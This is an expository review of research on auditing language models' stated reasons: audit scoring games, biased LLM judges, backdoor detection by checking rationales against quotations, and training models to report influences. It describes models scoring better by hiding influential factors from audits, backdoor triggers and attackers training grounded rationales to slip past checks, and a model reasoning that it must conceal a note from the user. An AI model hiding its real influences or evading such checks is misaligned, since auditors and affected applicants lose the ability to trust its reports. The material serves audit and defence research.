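The auditor can raise this chance by giving o3 more files, especially unusual ones, and by including text that a person can't see on the page.

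A company could also train a preference into the model and keep it too weak for the search to detect. *Distill to Detect* (2026) amplifies such preferences by training a small add-on to reproduce the difference between the suspect model and the original model it was made from. The add-on has so little capacity that it captures mainly the strongest difference, which then becomes visible in the generated text. The method requires the original model and the suspect model's raw scores for each possible next token, so an auditor with black-box access can't use it. It has not yet been extended to demographic stereotypes.

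## Scoring a model's own report of what mattered

The automated search needs a judge to read each rationale and decide whether it mentions a factor. An auditor can avoid this step by giving the model a list of factors and asking it to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each one influenced its decision. The auditor can then change the factors one at a time and compare the ratings with the effects on the decision. Testing all 152 loan factors in Arcuschin and colleagues' study three times on each of their 2,500 applications would take 1.14 million queries.

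An auditor with a smaller budget has to choose which factors to check, and this choice can make a dishonest report score better than an honest one. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem as a verification game. The auditor first commits to a scoring formula and a rule for choosing the checks. The model then submits its ratings, and the auditor checks and scores some of them.

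### Influence, estimate and score

Let $M(x)$ be the model's decision on application $x$, and let $x^{\setminus j,v}$ be the same application with factor $j$ replaced by another value $v$, drawn at random from a set of alternatives. The influence of the factor is the probability that the replacement changes the decision:

$$\Delta_j = P_v\left(M(x^{\setminus j,v}) \neq M(x)\right)$$

The auditor can't observe this probability directly, so she makes $n$ replacements and records the share that change the decision, $\hat{D}_j$. This estimate is right on average, with variance $\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)/n$. With three trials, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it can't match a true influence of 0.5.

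If the model rates the factors $p_1, \dots, p_m$, its score is

$$S = -\sum_{j \text{ checked}} (p_j - \hat{D}_j)^2$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the Counterfactual Brier Score, after a formula that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging probability forecasts. The best possible score is 0. For a factor that the auditor checks, the expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_j - \hat{D}_j)^2\right] = (p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

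An honest rating makes the first part zero. The second part is noise in the auditor's measurement, and it worsens an honest model's score as much as a dishonest one's. If the auditor chooses the checks in advance, the model's rating can't change the noise, so an honest rating gives the best expected score.

### Why silence pays

An auditor can save money by concentrating checks on the factors the model calls important. If the model rates factor $j$ at $p_j$ and the auditor has $k$ checks, that factor gets an expected $k\,p_j / \sum_l p_l$ of them. If the model rates every factor 0, the auditor runs no checks.

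Suppose two factors each have an influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check one of them with three trials. The noise is $0.25/3 \approx 0.083$. An honest report rates both factors 0.5, so its expected score is −0.083 whichever factor the auditor checks. A silent report rates both 0 and scores 0 because the auditor never checks it. If the auditor instead picks the factor by a coin toss, the silent report's expected score falls to $-(0.5^2 + 0.083) = -0.333$.

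| | Checks follow the report | Checks are random |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest report (0.5, 0.5)** | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| **Silent report (0, 0)** | 0 | −0.333 |

An empty report scores best in this example only because it leads to no checks. An auditor could easily respond to empty reports by checking at random, but hiding a single factor can also improve the score. Suppose an applicant's debt has an influence of 1 and her religion 0.5. Checks on debt add no noise, since every replacement changes the decision. An honest report directs a third of the checks to religion and scores −0.028 on average. A report that rates debt accurately but religion 0 directs every check to debt and scores a perfect 0. It also looks much more like a real rationale than an empty report does.

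### Why a bonus leads to exaggeration

The auditor could try giving the model a bonus for naming factors, such as 0.25 points whenever she checks a factor that it rated above 0. If the applicant's hobby had no influence and the model rates it 0.3, a check brings a penalty of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and a bonus of 0.25, so the model gains 0.16 points from a false claim. In general, with a bonus of $b$, any rating between 0 and $\sqrt{b}$ for an irrelevant factor scores higher on that factor than an honest 0.

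Zhang and colleagues make this argument for one factor at a time. If the auditor always runs the same number of checks on the factors the model names, the total bonus is the same whether the model names one factor or five, and naming an irrelevant factor helps only by drawing checks away from noisier ones. The bonus itself rewards padding the list when a longer list brings more checks, for example when the auditor has three checks and the model has named only one factor.

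### Random checks

The remedy is to choose at least some of the checks without looking at the report. If a share $\alpha$ of the budget is random and the rest follows the ratings, factor $j$ receives

$$\sigma_j = \alpha\,\frac{k}{m} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{k\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

In the two-factor example, honesty still scores −0.083, while silence now scores $-0.333\alpha$, so honesty scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds one quarter. The auditor needs no extra queries, because she only reassigns some of her existing checks.

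The share she needs depends on how strong the influences are. If all the factors have the same influence $\Delta$, Zhang and colleagues' threshold simplifies to

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1-\Delta}{1-\Delta+n\Delta}$$

With three trials per factor and an influence of 0.05, a model scores better by reporting the influence than by omitting it only if more than 86 per cent of the checks are random. Thirty trials per factor would lower this threshold to 39 per cent. Weak influences are hard to police this way because the noise is large compared with the penalty for hiding them.

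The threshold is also based on comparing honesty only with complete silence. Zhang and colleagues report that honesty beat every partial distortion they simulated once 10 per cent of the checks were random. But a small understatement can still score higher than honesty. In the example with debt and religion, if half the checks are random, the best-scoring rating for religion is about 0.48 instead of 0.5. An auditor would notice religion at either value, so the difference hardly matters.

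She could remove the noise penalty by subtracting an estimate of it, $\hat{D}_j(1-\hat{D}_j)/(n-1)$, from the squared error of each checked factor. An honest report would then score 0 on average under any rule. A silent report would still tie with an honest one if the report determined all the checks, but choosing any share of them at random would break the tie.

Checks that depend on a report aren't always harmful. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, studied students who grade one another's work and earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. In one of their settings, most assignments are good and three students grade each one. To keep honest grading each student's best choice, the assistant must grade half the assignments when checking everyone at the same rate, but only 18 per cent when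 checking about 10 per cent of "good" reports and 29 per cent of "bad" ones. These students want to be checked because they can't earn a reward otherwise. Under the Counterfactual Brier Score, however, a check can only lose points, so a report that avoids checks is valuable.

### Tests on five models

Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always seeks the highest expected score. They gave it 4,000 sets of measured influences, which came from asking five models (three versions of Qwen and two of DeepSeek-V4) 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table shows what the agent did with the factors.

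| Rule for choosing checks | Rated accurately | Hidden | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the report | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Follow the report, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Random | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the agent probably rated accurately only the factors that had no influence, and concealed nearly every factor that mattered. This is likely because the share it rated accurately equals the share exaggerated in the second row, and the bonus leads the agent to exaggerate factors that have no influence. Making 10 per cent of the checks random restored honest ratings for about 98 per cent of factors. Two other standard scoring formulas gave almost the same result. However, influences measured in three trials can't take values like 0.05, so these simulations leave out the weak influences that need a larger share of random checks.

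The real models' ratings were often poor even when nobody gave them a reason to misreport. Each score is one minus the average squared error, so 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.965 on maths word problems, 0.783 on questions about ten paragraphs of text, 0.709 on questions that test for social bias and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. A report that rates every factor 0.5 scores at least 0.75, because no error can exceed 0.5. All five models scored below 0.75 on the bias questions, which are the closest to an auditor's concerns.

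In a separate experiment, the models chose from a menu of reports that included an honest, a silent and an exaggerated one. When the menu showed the expected reward for each, they almost always chose the silent report if checks followed the report, and the honest one if checks were random. This shows little more than that the models can pick the largest number in a list. When the menu described the rule but left out the rewards, they chose the honest report under random checks much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, their choices moved in the predicted direction, most clearly for the two strongest models. Current models evidently follow the incentive when they are shown the rewards, but don't reliably work it out for themselves.

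A deployed model also gains nothing from a good score unless something depends on it, for example if a developer used the score in training or a company needed a certain score to pass an audit. A company facing such an audit would have a reason to work out the scoring rule, and it could instruct the model how to rate the factors. Zhang and colleagues tested such instructions on 30 bias questions, telling the models to rate every factor high or every factor low. The scores fell in both cases, but the auditor had checked every factor. If the auditor had used the model's ratings to choose which factors to check, an instruction to rate only religion 0 would have kept religion from being checked.

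### How good a guide is the report?

Under a mixed rule, the auditor still directs part of her budget by the model's ratings, which makes sense only if they contain some information. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that such ratings do. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed random preferences, such as for low ceilings in flats, and then asked how heavily the models weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights the models used, and at about 0.75 after the models were trained to report accurately.

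Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred from models' earlier choices which of four attributes drove each new choice. The attribute the model named as most important matched the inferred one 61 per cent of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36 per cent of the time. So the named attribute often mattered, but the inferred one was the better one to check.

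In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models match clients with financial advisers, using 18 facts about each client, and rate how risky prompts were. They asked the models for the three factors that had influenced them most. In 57.6 per cent of the adviser cases and 25.8 per cent of the prompt cases, at least one factor the model hadn't named had more influence than the weakest one it had. This test is easy to fail with 18 facts, because it compares the strongest of the fifteen unnamed facts with the weakest of the three named ones. But in the adviser task, the three named factors had an average influence of 0.58 and the three strongest unnamed ones averaged 0.56, so an auditor who checked only the named factors would have missed others that mattered about as much.

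Some importance scores may not reflect any attempt to measure influence. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models how they had arrived at their scores, and several answers described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

### What changing one factor can miss

Suppose a model approves any applicant who has either a high income or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, changing only one of them doesn't change the decision. Each factor therefore has an influence of 0, and a report that neither mattered gets a perfect score, even though the approval depended on the applicant having at least one of them. Pawar and colleagues partly address this with a second test, which keeps one factor and masks the others to see whether the decision stays the same. Here it would show that a high income was enough. Testing every combination isn't feasible because the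 number of combinations doubles with each added factor.

The measured influence also depends on what the auditor replaces a factor with. In one bias question, Helen does badly on the maths part of an interview while John does well, and the model answered that John is good at maths. It rated gender's influence as 0, but its answer changed when the identities were swapped, which Zhang and colleagues present as a hidden reliance on gender. But if the swap exchanged the two people, the correct answer changed too, so a model with no stereotype would also have switched. In another case, a model replied that the text didn't provide the answer, and its reply changed when the researchers altered any of the ten paragraphs. They compared answers by exact wording, so a refusal in different words would have counted as a change.

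The choice of factors also affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors in the bias questions into two broad groups, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794. Neither random checks nor the automated search can cover a factor that nobody has listed.

### Companies that choose what to disclose

A company faces a similar choice when an audit starts from its own statements. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but employers decide whether the law covers them. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months, though some of the employers who published nothing may have had nothing to audit. In December 2025 the State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had trouble finding violations, particularly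 when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to a statement reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of leading AI companies verify the companies' claims and also compare their practices with outside standards. The comparison serves the same purpose as the random checks, because it gives the auditor something to examine even when a company claims very little. A regulator could go further and pick employers at random from a business register, including those that say they use no AI.

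The small random share that was enough in the simulations may not be enough here. In the verification game, honesty costs only a little measurement noise, but a company that admits to discrimination may face lawsuits and lose customers. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, and *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) cites work by Border and Sobel from 1987 on choosing payments and audit probabilities to deter people from under-reporting their wealth. In a simple version, admitting a bias costs the company $L$, and hiding it costs $L + F$ if an audit finds it, which happens with probability $q$. Admitting it is cheaper only if

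$$q(L+F) > L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > \frac{1-q}{q}\,L$$

If random checks would uncover the bias 10 per cent of the time, the extra penalty for hiding it has to be more than nine times the loss from admitting it.

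## Checking rationales against quoted evidence

To measure a factor's influence, an auditor has to change it and run the model again. Comparing a rationale with the text it describes takes less work, especially if the rationale quotes that text. In one 2026 experiment, model judges had to write down quotations before stating a preference. In another, auditors detected a model that someone had tampered with by finding rationales that did not match the text.

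### Similar texts under different labels

Companies and researchers often use a language model as a judge, which reads two texts, picks the better one and gives a reason. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels attached to the texts change the choice or the reason. They call a judge cue-invariant if the labels change neither. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ the labels, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the rationale. The two conditions are

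$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

where $\phi$ is any measurable property of the rationale, such as how much it praises detail. A judge can meet the first condition and fail the second by giving the same verdict for reasons that shift with the label.

In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model. One human reader called 94 of 100 sampled pairs ties, and another called 92 ties. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each compared 1,000 pairs. In four conditions, the judges saw no labels; labels crediting summary A to a language model and B to an older extraction method; the same labels swapped; or a credible-looking but meaningless badge. In a fifth, the researchers corrected the swapped labels after the judge had answered.

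The judges gave a verdict directly, after considering four criteria, or after recording quoted evidence. The table shows the percentage of verdicts for A, for B and for a tie, averaged over the five judges.

| Labels | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 / 49 / 0 | 14 / 9 / 76 | 5 / 5 / 89 |
| A credited to a language model | 92 / 8 / 0 | 79 / 7 / 14 | 6 / 5 / 89 |
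| Swapped | 86 / 14 / 0 | 78 / 8 / 14 | 6 / 6 / 89 |
| Meaningless badge | 76 / 24 / 0 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 6 / 6 / 89 |

Labels clearly changed the direct verdicts, but the result with swapped labels is puzzling. If the judges favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label, swapping the labels should have led them to choose B, but they still chose A 86 per cent of the time. The paper also contradicts itself about this result, reporting almost no movement towards the swapped label in its main text but describing the judges as following it in its appendix.

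The late correction is also hard to interpret. Judges giving direct verdicts changed 76 to 85 per cent of them after seeing the corrected labels. Mistral-7B changed 76 per cent, yet it had chosen A in every pair whether it was first shown the swapped labels or the original ones, so the corrected labels gave it no obvious reason to change. It may have reacted to being corrected rather than to the labels themselves, much as the models in Chua and Evans's tests gave up answers when a user asked whether they were sure. Repeating the same labels as a "correction" would test this.

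The figures for rationales are less reliable still. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues turned each rationale into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{label}}, e_{\text{no label}})}{2}$$

The reported averages of 0.75 to 0.81 would, by this formula, correspond to cosines of −0.5 to −0.62. The two rationales would then point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. A second measure was the share of rationales that resembled a description of the favoured label more than a description of the other label. No judge scored above about 0.43, and a score below 0.5 means that most rationales were closer to the description of the other label.

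The tests of style gave clearer results. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences, 4 to 11 per cent of direct verdicts moved towards it, and 30 to 55 per cent of the rationales used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail. More assertive wording moved a similar share of verdicts.

### Labels, citations and the reasons judges give

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used a cleaner design, in which the two responses exchange labels. The label's effect is the difference

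$$P(\text{choose 1} \mid \text{labels } a, b) - P(\text{choose 1} \mid \text{labels } b, a)$$

Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. Claude 3 Haiku favoured stories dated 2025 over stories dated 1950 by 71 percentage points and never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B favoured stories by "educated" authors by 74 points, but mentioned education in only 13 per cent of its rationales for stories, compared with 76 per cent for factual answers. Gender labels had no consistent effect, with differences between −6 and 4 points.

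Ethnicity produced the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46 per cent of its rationales for factual answers, although the label shifted its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who searched rationales for suspicious labels would therefore have flagged ethnicity and missed the dates.

Newer judges are less affected by some of these cues. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, rewrote wrong answers to make them more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99 per cent of the time when the wrong answer merely sounded confident, but only 79 per cent when the wrong answer cited invented studies. Warning the judge about false authority beforehand corrected 62 of its 106 errors, while asking it to review its own verdict for bias corrected 28. In these reviews, the model typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still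 labelled its verdict unbiased.

Citations can sway a judge even when they add nothing. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, but added source labels and evidence blocks to one answer in each pair. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 picked the answer with these additions 86 per cent of the time, and in its rationales it often described such answers as better supported or more verifiable. Any audit that asks for quotations runs this risk, because an answer that looks well sourced can persuade a human or model reader whatever the quotations say.

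### Recording evidence before a preference

The remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect its evidence before it takes a side. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages each note relies on. It may not edit these notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the summary with the higher total wins:

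$$\text{total}_i = \sum_{c} w_c \, \text{score}_c(\text{notes}_i)$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. The closing justification may refer only to the recorded evidence.

With this procedure, labels moved the average verdicts by less than one percentage point. The judges revised only 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts after the late correction, and padding changed at most 2 per cent. Considering the criteria without recording evidence did not help. Without recorded evidence, labels cut the share of ties from 76 to about 14 per cent, and padding changed more verdicts than it did with no procedure, perhaps because headings such as completeness let the judges justify rewarding length.

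The main weakness is that the evidence-first judges answered "tie" 89 per cent of the time. That is usually correct for paraphrases, and the few remaining verdicts split evenly under every label, so the labels seem to have stopped influencing those too. But a judge that always answered "tie" would also be unaffected by labels, and it would be useless. Tapwal and colleagues did compare language-model summaries with much weaker extracted ones, but those counts contain no ties and appear to come from direct verdicts, so they don't show whether the evidence-first judge still recognises a better summary.

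Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers in which the decorated answer lacked a necessary step of reasoning. Both human readers preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs. When told to put correctness first and ignore citations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer 71.5 per cent of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer only 2 per cent of the time.

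A two-step procedure did much better. A model first removes the citation formatting and records what each answer supports and omits, and a judge then compares those records. Across five judges, this procedure picked the plain answer at least 96.5 per cent of the time. Like Proof-Before-Preference, it records the evidence before the comparison, so an evidence-first judge can still tell good answers from bad ones. But it costs five to six times as much as a single verdict, and the first step already does part of the judging by noting what is missing.

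Tapwal and colleagues also tested only summaries and small models, and reported no confidence intervals. Their design also lets the judge see the labels while it writes its notes. Locking the notes stops the judge from rewriting them later, but it can still choose quotations that suit the labels.

In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of leak in a system that screens Bitcoin transactions for money laundering. One model gathers evidence about a transaction and a second model judges it. The researchers hid the risk score from the second model, but the first had seen it. Among lawful transactions, simple features of the evidence, such as how many wallets the first model had looked up, still distinguished those with high risk scores from those with low ones, at 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An auditor who wants notes that the label hasn't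 influenced should therefore hide it from everyone who collects the evidence.

### A hidden trigger and an ungrounded summary

A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into a model. The attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a rare word or a particular sentence. The model behaves normally on everything else, so ordinary tests don't reveal the rule. Anyone who knows the trigger can place it in a document, much as applicants hide text in résumés. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write the counterfactual pair that would expose the backdoor.

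Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, look for the trigger's effect on the rationale instead. They ask the model for a label and a one-sentence summary of its answer, and calculate a score they call Groundedness Drift:

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{words}},\, G_{\text{clause}}\}$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the text $x$. $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the summary's similarity to the closest clause of the text, with more weight on rare words.

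Suppose a film review says "I had to look away, this was awful", and a trigger makes the model label it positive. If the model summarises its answer as "charming and heartfelt", none of the summary's content words appear in the review, so the drift is 1. An honest summary such as "awful, hard to look at" shares two of its three content words with the review, so its drift is at most 1/3.

The auditor sets the threshold with 256 ordinary texts. She groups them by the label the model gave, $\hat{y}_i$, and finds the level that only a share $\alpha$ of each group exceeds:

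$$\tau(y) = Q_{1-\alpha}\{D(x_i) : \hat{y}_i = y\}$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the corresponding quantile. With $\alpha = 0.05$, she accepts about one false alarm in 20 ordinary texts. She sends a new text for review if its drift exceeds the threshold for the label it received. She needs only black-box access and no example of the trigger.

Liu and Zou planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets and four families of trigger: single rare words, fixed sentences, pairs of rare words and natural-looking sentences. Before any check, the triggers produced the attacker's label at least 98.7 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of triggered texts that received the attacker's label and passed the check at the 5 per cent budget. Each range covers the four trigger families.

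| Dataset | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0–0.7 | 0–0.4 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0–0.6 | 0 |
| Types of question | 0 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 1.3–1.9 | 1.3–1.4 |
| News topics | 1.2–50.3 | 1.0 |

In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2 per cent got through. The three exceptions all involved Qwen and news topics, and the highest rate was 50.3 per cent, with the natural-looking sentence as the trigger. Only 1 per cent got through with Mistral on the same trigger and dataset, so the failure depends on how the model writes its summaries.

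A competing method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. It let at least 42 per cent of the attacks through in every combination, and usually nearly all of them. The summary "charming and heartfelt" supports the answer "positive", so the contradiction can be found only by comparing the summary with the review.

The false-alarm rates in this comparison stayed below 5 per cent partly because the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same clean texts they used to measure false alarms. In a smaller test with cutoffs from the separate set of 256 texts, the rate reached 7 per cent.

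These attacks also forced answers that were clearly wrong given the text. When a cue instead tips a close decision, the model still has plenty of real facts to cite. In the loan case that Arcuschin and colleagues described, Claude used figures from the applicant's file to justify both refusing and approving the loan, so Groundedness Drift would probably not have flagged any influence of religion.

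### When the attacker also shapes the rationale

Liu and Zou then assumed an attacker who knows about the check and trains the model to give the false label together with a summary grounded in the text. On Qwen and news topics, Groundedness Drift's score for ranking triggered texts above clean ones fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, little better than guessing at best.

Their stronger check, Unsupported Groundedness, examines texts that pass the first one. It asks the model for a label $y$ and up to two exact quotations, and discards any quotation that isn't in the text. The model then labels each quotation on its own. If $V_\ell$ is the share of quotations that receive label $\ell$, the first score is

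$$D_{\text{sup}} = \max_{\ell \neq y} V_\ell - V_y$$

It is −1 when every quotation leads back to the original label and 1 when they all lead to the same different label.

The second score, $D_{\text{doc}}$, is the share of failed checks on the document. Up to five separate pieces of the text should each receive the original label, as should the quotations taken together, but the text without the quotations should not. The auditor compares both scores with those of clean texts and flags the document if the more unusual of the two exceeds its threshold. The whole procedure can take 12 queries.

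| | 10% false-alarm budget | 20% false-alarm budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Groundedness Drift** | 69–92% got through | 46–86% got through |
| **Unsupported Groundedness** | 46–63% got through | 43–51% got through |

The stronger check helped with every trigger family, but it still missed nearly half or more of the attacks, even when the auditor accepted two to four times as many false alarms as before. Liu and Zou found that 50 to 68 per cent of triggered texts with at least one valid quotation still passed the check at the threshold set from clean texts, so broken quotations don't explain the failure.

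A genuine quotation can mislead the check. In a constructed example, a trigger sentence makes the model label a sports article "science", and the model quotes that sentence as its evidence. The model labels the quotation alone "science" and the article without it "sports". The quotation passes both of these checks because the tampered model itself produces the labels. Only the checks on pieces of the article can reveal the attack. If the model labels four of the five pieces "sports", four of the seven checks fail and $D_{\text{doc}} \approx 0.57$. A human reader or an independent model might notice that the quoted sentence has nothing to do with science.

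### What a quotation can establish

Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source text, but a matching rule that is too strict can miss real quotations. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged answers against professional codes of ethics and quoted the passage behind each violation. A strict search found 62 per cent of the 1,343 quotations in the answers. Ignoring formatting symbols and allowing partial matches raised this to 94 per cent. An auditor who used the strict rule would have concluded that the model invented hundreds of quotations that the looser search found.

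An exact quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and quote a source for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 per cent and partly supported most of the rest. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85 per cent, so the model had usually made a supportable claim but quoted too little. Another model judged the support, but a reader could do the same using only the claim and the quotation.

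Even an exact quotation from a real rule may be irrelevant to the case. Chaughule and colleagues replaced the regulations in their money-laundering cases with ones that did not apply. Llama 3.1 70B still flagged at least 97 per cent of the violating cases. It quoted an inapplicable clause word for word in 103 of 138 such flags, and every quotation passed the system's check that the quoted words existed.

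Quoting evidence does not show that it caused the verdict. When Chaughule and colleagues changed only the risk score, from 0.10 to 0.90, all four models they tested reversed their verdict on every real Bitcoin transaction under the system's own prompt. When the evidence consisted of readable descriptions of suspicious behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B changed its verdict in only 15 per cent of cases. It was reasonable to consult the score when the evidence consisted of anonymous numbers, but an auditor would learn of the score's influence only by changing it.

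The judge may not have made the decision. In the full system, a fixed rule flagged any transaction linked to a wallet with a high enough risk score, regardless of the judge's verdict. This rule accounted for about 94 per cent of the system's tendency to flag transactions, as measured by Shapley's method, which SHAP also uses to divide credit. The judge's quotations can be accurate and relevant even when its verdict made no difference, so an auditor of such a system has to switch off its components one at a time to find out which of them determined the outcome.

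## Training models to report what influenced them

Quotations can be accurate and still leave out what decided the case, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to report its influences. Developers can try to train models to do this, but the planted-hint experiments revealed two obstacles. Reward models tend to prefer responses that omit a cue, and a model ordered to report cues also reports ones that aren't there. The training therefore has to discourage both omissions and false reports. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards the model when $M = I$, where $I$ is 1 if a factor changed the decision and 0 if not, and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the factor and 0 if not.

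### Rewarding reasons that predict behaviour

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses prediction to train models to report what influenced them. A second model, the simulator, reads a question containing a cue, along with the first model's chain of thought and answer, and predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. Suppose the first model would choose A without the cue, but chooses B because the question mentions that a professor prefers B. If its chain of thought states that the evidence favours A but that it will defer to the professor, the simulator can correctly predict A. If the chain of thought argues for B on its merits, the simulator will wrongly predict B. The simulator will also be wrong if the chain of thought reports deferring to the professor when the model would have chosen B anyway.

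In symbols, the chain of thought $r_o$ counts as faithful if

$$g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c$$

where $g$ is the simulator, $x_o$ and $y_o$ are the question with the cue and its answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the question without the cue and its answer.

The method has five steps, and the last four repeat in each round of training. The researchers first insert cues into up to 1,000 questions with two options each, and keep the originals as the other half of each counterfactual pair. The model answers both versions. The simulator makes one prediction with the chain of thought and one without it. When the chain leads to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that works. The last step makes the faithful chains ($r^+$) more likely and the unfaithful ones ($r^-$) less likely by minimising

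$$-R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\,R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\right)$$

The weight $R$ is 5 for a chain that changes whether the simulator predicts correctly, compared with seeing the answer alone, and lower for other chains.

The cues included a user's opinion, an outside authority and a fake answer key. Six cues were used for training and six only for testing. On MMLU, the training cues changed 35 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's answers and the test cues changed 16 per cent, while random variation changed 4 per cent.

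Hase and Potts score the results with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of swayed answers that the simulator detects. A model scores 0 if it always reports a cue or never reports one.

| Model and test | G before | G after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, trained cues | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, unseen cues | 35% | 70% |
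| Qwen3-235B, cues against an option | 53% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medical questions after training on MMLU | 25% | 72% |

The gain on unseen cues was almost as large as on trained ones. Prompting was much less effective. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked added 11 points, while training added 36. The training usually lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, recall for gpt-oss-120b rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. These rates imply a gain in $G$ of more than 50 points, but Hase and Potts report gains of 31 to 48 points across their four main datasets, so one of the figures is probably wrong. If the rates are right, and a cue swayed 50 of 1,000 loan decisions, an auditor would get about 44 true reports and at most 29 false ones. That is far better than the result of Mehta's instruction to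 report hints, with which only 7 per cent of reports would have been true. However, Hase and Potts measured false alarms only on questions that contained a cue, and the simulator was given both versions of each question, so it could compare them to find the cue.

In one question, a woman had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and asked whether this was a big deal. The prompt included a cue that the user thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed that the act was minor. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It gave the same answer as before, but a reader could now see that the user's opinion had influenced it.

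The reader would need access to the thinking text, though. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b asked for a one-letter visible answer, and the training did not change that. In another case, the trained model followed a fake note marking the wrong answer as correct, and reasoned that it must not show the note to the user. This training would not help a refused applicant who saw only the final answer.

### Where the training fails

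Hase and Potts trained a model directly on cues against an option, such as a comment marking an answer as incorrect. It learned to report these cues perfectly on the training questions but barely improved on new ones. The researchers suspect that negation is the difficulty. In a yes-or-no decision, an argument against approval is also an argument for refusal, so a person who wants a refusal can often word the argument either way.

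The method also helped little when questions changed in ways other than cues. The researchers had a model write related questions, for instance by swapping the entities or asking for the least instead of the most. Training improved the simulator's predictions by about 2 points on one dataset and not at all on MMLU. On two datasets, the improvement came from more consistent answers, not from the reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to these questions either.

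A further experiment suggests why. The researchers put the cue only in the second question, so the model would have had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and it ended up guessing which cue to discuss. A loan applicant's religion is at least in the file, but the model has to recognise it as worth reporting among dozens of ordinary facts, and none of the twelve cues tested whether it can.

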